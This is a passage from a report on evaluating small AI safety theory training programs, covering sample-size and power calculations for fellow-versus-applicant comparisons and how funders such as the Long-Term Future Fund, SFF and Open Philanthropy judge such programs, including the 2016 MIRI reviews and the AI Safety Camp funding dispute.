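*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates, and 7.85 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent target. For 50 and 30 percent this gives 7.85 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90. Smaller effects need far more people.

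| Near-misses in the field | Fellows in the field | Power with 20 in each group | Needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 48% | about 40 |
| 30% | 50% | 25% | about 90 |
| 30% | 40% | 10% | about 350 |
| 30% | 38% | 8% | about 550 |

The 8-point gap in the last row is close to Arb's main estimate for AI Safety Camp, but no theory program will have 550 alumni soon.

A full regression discontinuity needs even more people, because the evaluator has to estimate how outcomes change with score as well as the jump at the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly and the evaluator fits a separate straight line on each side, matching the precision of a simple comparison takes four times as many people, so the 90 in each group become about 360. A small program will therefore do better to compare fellows with near-misses directly, accepting that the two groups may differ slightly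 from the start.

Larger programs outside AI have run into the same limit. *The Harold Amos Medical Faculty Development Program*, an evaluation of an American program for medical faculty, covered 124 scholars and unsuccessful applicants, and its researchers warned that this might be too few to find differences in promotion and retention. They also thought unsuccessful applicants might have gained advice and mentoring from applying, which would make the program's effect look smaller than it was. The same could happen in a theory program whose organisers discuss an applicant's ideas at length before rejecting the application.

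Finding enough applicants who narrowly missed admission is also a problem. Iliad rejected only 24 applicants to its April 2026 Intensive, so a comparison group as large as the cohort of 16 would include two-thirds of them, some of whom were far from being admitted. Refine had five participants, too few for a reliable test however an evaluator used its applicants.

One reader of Thomas-Walters's proposal, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, worried that people would conclude a program does not work when the study was too small to detect a worthwhile effect. Another replied that this conclusion requires a different test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than some amount that would matter. With 20 people in each group, that test would almost never succeed either. It is better to publish the estimate with its interval, so that data from the next cohort can narrow it.

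Differences in rare successes are even harder to detect, since many cohorts of 20 will contain none. Suppose one near-miss in twenty does outstanding work, and a program doubles that rate to one fellow in ten. That would be a superb program, but with 20 people in each group, the near-misses would include at least as many outstanding people as the fellows about 39 percent of the time, and more about 17 percent of the time. Detecting the doubling with 80 percent power would take about 430 people in each group.

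### Pooling programs and years

The simplest way to enlarge a study is to combine several years of one program. *Integrating clinical and research training in child psychiatry* describes a program that took only 30 trainees in 15 years. Its evaluators compared them with 60 applicants of similar rank who had trained elsewhere. When trainees are scarce, using two comparison people for each one helps a little. With 20 fellows, using 40 near-misses instead of 20 raises the power to detect a difference between rates of 50 and 30 percent from 25 to about 33 percent, although the extra near-misses will usually have scored further below the cutoff.

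PIBBSS has had more than 73 alumni, close to the 90 needed to detect a 20-point effect. Adding AFFINE's thirty participants would provide enough, though their 18-month outcomes will not be available until late 2027. The combined study would probably include a few outstanding researchers in each group. To also show how many people one program rejected and another accepted, the programs would have to share applicants' names. Kairos, one of the 17 organisations in the audit, is building a database of program participants and job applicants who have agreed to be listed.

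Pooling programs would not make their application scores comparable. An applicant who scored seven at PIBBSS might have scored five elsewhere, so an evaluator should compare each fellow only with near-misses from the same program and year, then average the differences. That average could hide differences between programs. If half the fellows attended a program that raised the share working in the field from 30 to 70 percent, and the other half attended one that left it at 30, the pooled result would be 50 percent against 30. A funder who saw only that result might support both programs, including the one that had no effect.

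Pooling cohorts from different programs could also hide the results for theory. If one MATS cohort of 120 were combined with one PIBBSS cohort of 20, PIBBSS would supply a seventh of the fellows, and the result would mostly reflect training for experimental research. The programs would also have to agree on an outcome, and if they chose any full-time job in AI safety, the pooled result would not show who had stayed in theory. To learn anything about theory, the evaluators would have to record the kind of work each person does and publish the theory programs' results separately, even though those groups would be too small for a firm conclusion.

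## What funders say they look for

Funders often decide within months of one cohort whether to support the next, years before a comparison of participants with narrowly rejected applicants could help them. Most go by their opinion of the organisers, the plan and the program's record, and only some ask for measured results. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Refine, also supported the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship. PIBBSS lists it as a funder alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Fund and the Foresight Institute.

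### People and plans

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The fund's scope, posted on the fundraising site Manifund, included training for researchers who work to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. Parikh thought full-time grantmakers rarely know an area well enough to back a promising idea that others overlook or look down on. He also thought the fund's record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement", and gave this as the main reason for closing the fund instead of handing its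 name to a new team.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, also leaves most of the decision to individuals. Applicants usually need a quick grant from a "Speculator", a trusted person who weighs the fund's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning. A group of "Recommenders" (six in the main track for 2026) then considers the applications. Each states how valuable more money for an application would be, and software lets them take turns allocating the budget (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They must skim every eligible application but need not evaluate them all. The fund warns past grantees that new Recommenders may see their work differently.

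Much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money went through a platform with a similar method. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, explains that a funder can follow the recommendations of chosen evaluators, and that no one can veto a grant. If an evaluator who directs $2 million ranks a $180,000 theory seminar among the best uses of that money, the seminar gets the full amount even if everyone else ranks it last. If a second evaluator, who directs $1 million, wants to give it up to $90,000, the two split the first $90,000 two to one and the first evaluator pays the rest. An unusual program therefore needs strong support from only one evaluator, but it may have to find a different one the next time it seeks funding.

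Applicants to Lightcone Commons must describe what they are working on, how they would use the money, who is involved, and some logistical details. They do not have to report what earlier cohorts achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, suggests that funders who do not know the evaluators spend about ten hours reading their work and watching their debates, instead of the 50 or so hours it would take to judge the applications directly.

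Personal trust also mattered when AFFINE raised money on Manifund. Donors there can comment on proposals, and some people, called regrantors, have budgets to give away as they see fit. AFFINE wrote that it posted its proposal partly to show a private donor what relevant people thought of it. Abram Demski said he had some trust in the taste of two organisers he knew. Lucius Bushnaq gave weight to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's endorsement. Richard Ngo expected to contribute $5,000 to $10,000 if the organisers had good reason to expect strong candidates.

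Linda Linsefors, a founder of AI Safety Camp, endorsed AFFINE after an hour's call with one of its organisers. She then read the written proposal and found that it differed significantly from the plan she had heard, mainly because it put participants in fixed small groups. She was less excited but still wanted donors to fund it, because she trusted the people involved.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project examines plans more closely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists five criteria, which are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. It funds theory, including work in mathematics and learning theory, and a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and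 Stephen Morris on rules and incentives for AI systems. But its grants, of up to £1 million each, are for research projects, so a month-long seminar would be a poor fit. Feasibility is also hard to show when the applicant's aim is to work out what question to ask. The institute had planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely that year.

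### Track records and measured results

Some managers of the Long-Term Future Fund now make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists two main criteria: a clear account of how the work would reduce AI risk and a track record. The managers will accept a vaguer account if they think a project is good enough. A new program has no record of its own, so a funder has to look at its organisers' earlier work.

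The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also supports training for researchers, but usually with grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. AFFINE's first seminar cost slightly more than $150,000. EA Funds also thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships and courses but lacks organisations that can employ people. AFFINE's goal of training future founders could appeal to this fund, but a program meant only to train theorists would be harder to justify.

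Coefficient Giving comes closest to asking for measured results. In 2026 it ran its first open call for organisations that help people move into careers with high social impact, across all its areas of work, including global health and AI. It received 474 applications and gave about $13 million to 28 organisations. It judged grants for career advice and fellowships, the most common kinds, by how many career changes they could bring about per dollar. It estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, though this estimate is early and uncertain and covers about 85 percent of the grants.

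A theory program could be judged this way too, but it would look expensive unless the evaluator valued one theorist as much as several ordinary career changes. The underlying data are also uneven. Coefficient Giving, which wants measured results, saw "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes" and was considering a project to set clearer standards. In 2025, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it had said almost the same about groups that encourage charitable giving and was considering the same project.

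### How Open Philanthropy graded agent foundations in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which mainly worked on agent foundations. It found this work "especially difficult to evaluate", so it arranged reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. The twelve anonymous reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside experts, according to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote down beforehand how he expected the process to go.

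The outside experts judged a paper's novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity, and estimated how hard it would be for others to get similar results, for example whether a graduate student could do it in a month. The advisers assessed whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising its approach was compared with others.

One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that updates itself. Suppose a program installs a new version only after checking a proof that the version is safe, and each new version must do the same for its successor. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system above a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot simply prove that a successor using the same logic is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of systems in proof-checking software, where each level relies on a slightly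 stronger mathematical assumption than the one it checks. Kumar later became one of Refine's five outside judges.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of this paper.

| Question | Outside expert | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work good? | An "important milestone", exceptionally well written | A meaningful step, if the problem is real | Probably MIRI's most impressive work |
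| Does the problem matter for safe AI? | Not asked | Skeptical, but saw room for disagreement | Probably not |
| How promising is it, compared with other safety research? | Not asked | "Fairly typical" | "Less promising than usual" |

The outside expert guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The expert's main criticism was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. Both advisers said they weren't well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit. They doubted its relevance because they expected future AI systems to reason with probabilities or rules of thumb instead of proofs.

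Reviewers were less enthusiastic about "Inductive Coherence", a paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. One outside expert thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The expert advised taking this with a huge grain of salt because they had not read the papers carefully. Another was "not extremely impressed" and said the paper's importance was largely a subjective question.

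Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. MIRI (2016) called it the institute's largest grant so far and reported a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* (2016) explains that its advisers thought agent foundations could do less to reduce AI risk than other research. They agreed that the work would probably not help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because MIRI's research might improve, MIRI had described the alignment problem early, and the money would increase the supply of research. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so the advisers' scenario looks likely. Theorists still dispute whether their work is useless in that scenario.

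Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples and that neither it nor its companion paper was very compelling alone. One paper gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, so that claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities that add up to more than one. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of pi expects a distant digit to be a 5 as often as a 3. The simplest methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and working out why led MIRI to logical induction, a more general theory that it was about to publish. The reviewers had graded the papers individually without seeing this theory, and the papers were mainly valuable as steps towards it.

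Soares thought the remaining disagreement was mostly about AI itself. He expected alignment to be very hard without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and he thought basic research could more easily change what kind of AI comes first. He also found it "really difficult" to explain the mathematical intuitions behind his choice of problems. He hoped others would find these intuitions easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving such problems or failing to.

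Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI despite giving it a lukewarm review in 2016. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years and explained that the first grant had been small because the funder was not convinced by MIRI's approach and had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years on the recommendation of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). The yearly rate rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million and then to about $1.33 million, and the 2019 grant came on top of what remained of the 2017 one. In total, Open Philanthropy committed about $6.9 million to MIRI within three years.

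One online critic thought the reviews showed that MIRI's output was unimpressive as well as irrelevant. MIRI's side replied that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI had submitted that was written for an academic audience. The critic thought that submitting technically weaker papers was a surprising mistake when people already doubted MIRI's technical quality. The dispute shows how much such a review depends on which work the reviewers see.

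A funder of a training program would have a harder job, because most participants produce early drafts instead of finished papers, and a small program rarely has enough money at stake to justify twelve reviewers. The funder could still usefully divide the labor the same way, by asking specialists only about the quality of the work and asking people with different expectations of AI whether the problem matters.

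### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

In 2023, AI Safety Camp ran short of money. Part of its earlier funding came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed, so the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. They had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund but could spend it only on stipends. Linsefors and her co-organiser, Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth camp, with its 26 projects, as volunteers. Linsefors had taken part in Refine in 2022, so at least three of Refine's five participants worked in the field afterwards.

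In the winter of 2023–24, the organisers asked for donations on Manifund. A minimal tenth camp would cost $58,000, almost all of it to pay two organisers. A fuller one would cost $313,000, including $185,000 in stipends. To support the request, they provided records of eight camps with 251 participants, lists of alumni's jobs, about 50 research outputs, and Arb Research's preliminary estimate of the cost per new researcher.

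Habryka had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. He said in an online discussion that he had mostly judged the people who would lead the next camp's projects, and that almost none of them or their research directions excited him. He had considered funding only the few teams he liked. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he did not want to rely on those camps' results because he thought the quality of project leads had since fallen markedly, and the new format depended on them more.

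A commenter thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason to decline, noting that all but two of the papers the camp listed were from 2021 or earlier and that MATS had become more prestigious. Others replied that the camp trained beginners, part-time and online, and that the list left out alumni's later work. Linsefors argued that MATS takes the strongest people and mentors, but that hundreds of others are also worth mentoring. She accepted any project whose leader could reasonably explain how it could help, because she thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet.

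Bushnaq, one of the alumni who called the camp pivotal, gave €5,000. He said that about four of the six people on his research team at Apollo Research had attended one of the camps. He was unimpressed by the field's funders and did not think their refusal was strong evidence against a project. Habryka agreed that a refusal was not strong evidence. He said there were few funders, so he learned only a little from whether a project had won a grant.

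The organisers raised enough money for a minimal tenth camp. In December 2024 they were still seeking funds for the next month's stipends and for salaries for an eleventh camp.

The organisers and Habryka used different evidence. Records of past alumni can show that the camp used to work, but they are a weaker guide to a new format with new leaders. Habryka's method could detect such a change, but it also made the grant depend on whether one person liked the research, and the camp existed partly to try ideas that established people did not like. A theory program has the same problem if its organisers choose participants for their unusual views and the grantmaker then judges those views.

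### Evaluations that stay private

The camp's organisers at first learned little from their rejection. They could tell donors only that the evaluator had guessed he was not very interested in most of their projects. Ellen thanked Habryka for the fuller public explanation, whose reasons included the quality of the project leads, which the organisers could act on.

Funders often know much more than they publish. PIBBSS gives the full version of its 2024 report only to funders, so the public cannot see how it assessed individual fellows. Ryan Kidd says Coefficient Giving has analyzed MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the analyses. One commenter wished it would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million. Coefficient Giving may have good evidence about MATS that a small theory program could use to set expectations, but nobody outside can check it. Kairos raised $50 million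 after publishing what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people, and its funders may also have seen better evidence than the public has.

There are good reasons to keep evaluations private. In a cohort of five, readers could easily identify a fellow whom a mentor criticized, and evaluators may be less frank if the applicant will read their comments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promises to get the applicant's permission before sharing its evaluations with anyone other than its advisers, affiliates and possible funders. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators decide who sees their assessments, though Habryka encourages them to share their assessments with all participating funders.

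Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews show that a funder can publish useful criticism of theoretical work without naming the critics. MIRI's staff read the grant page before publication, and Soares was able to answer the reviews point by point. EA Funds promises to explain a sample of its grants in quarterly reports. A funder could also publish its reasons for supporting or declining a training program while keeping comments on individuals private.

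### Does funding favor legible work?

AFFINE's organisers believe that funders reward legible output and that this draws programs away from foundational questions. The best evidence that funders prefer legible work is Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2016 grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave less partly because it could not judge the quality of MIRI's output. One observer thought MIRI might be doing useful theory but explaining it badly, and that Open Philanthropy suspected the work might have little value if MIRI could not explain that value clearly. A donor complained that Open Philanthropy had counted MIRI's papers, which the donor considered the wrong way to measure fundamental research.

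There is less evidence that programs change their research to suit funders. PIBBSS moved towards more concrete research, and its plans for 2025 included exploring funding for specific research directions. It could not open applications until it had funding, so it had a reason to propose what funders already liked. But it had other reasons to change, including the growing interest in language models. Ellen had heard of another organisation that had to adopt research directions that Open Philanthropy's staff favored, and he said he and Linsefors would not do that. His account is secondhand, and he had publicly criticized the funder. MIRI does not seem to have changed its research to suit funders, since Soares defended its choice of unfashionable problems and its grants still grew.

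Several grants also contradict the claim that funders mainly reward measured results. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Refine, which aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas. A private funder paid for the whole AFFINE seminar, even though its proposal warned that fellows would very likely produce no clearly promising research. If they did, the programs that published the most careful measurements should have the most money, but the 2026 audit of 17 programs found roughly the opposite.

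Funders have a reason to accept poor measurements. EA Funds describes its early-stage grants as hits-based giving, and judging each grant by its early output would defeat the purpose. But the approach works best with many grants. If one theory program in ten trains an outstanding researcher, a funder that supports five programs has a 41 percent chance of at least one success, and a funder that supports 20 has an 88 percent chance. There are too few small theory programs for a funder to learn quickly whether it chose well.

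Trusting people's judgement only helps if somebody checks it, and the existing checks come early. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund adjusts the budgets of about 20 Speculators through "impact futures". The fund settles these in the next grant round, long before theoretical work has proved itself, so a Speculator does well by predicting what other evaluators will like. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2 percent of the money given on their advice, so their pay depends on persuading funders now, whether or not the research succeeds later.

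Evaluators also favor people they already know. Most of those who endorsed AFFINE had met or worked with its organisers, and one reader of Parikh's announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding the money. The AI Safety Camp organisers blamed their funding shortage partly on having spent little time networking with funders. Coefficient Giving's open call suggests that funders can miss many applicants they don't know. Several of its strongest applications came from organisations the funder had not known about, and many came from outside the effective altruism network. To win a grant, a theory program probably needs someone respected to vouch for it, though it may not need papers.

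Funders could test the claim about legibility with applications they already hold. They could ask readers who do not know which proposals were funded to rate how soon each one promises public output and how well the evaluators knew the applicants. If proposals promising earlier output were funded more often among applicants the evaluators knew equally well, AFFINE's organisers would have a strong case. The funders would have to do this themselves or share the data in confidence, because public grant lists leave out declined proposals.
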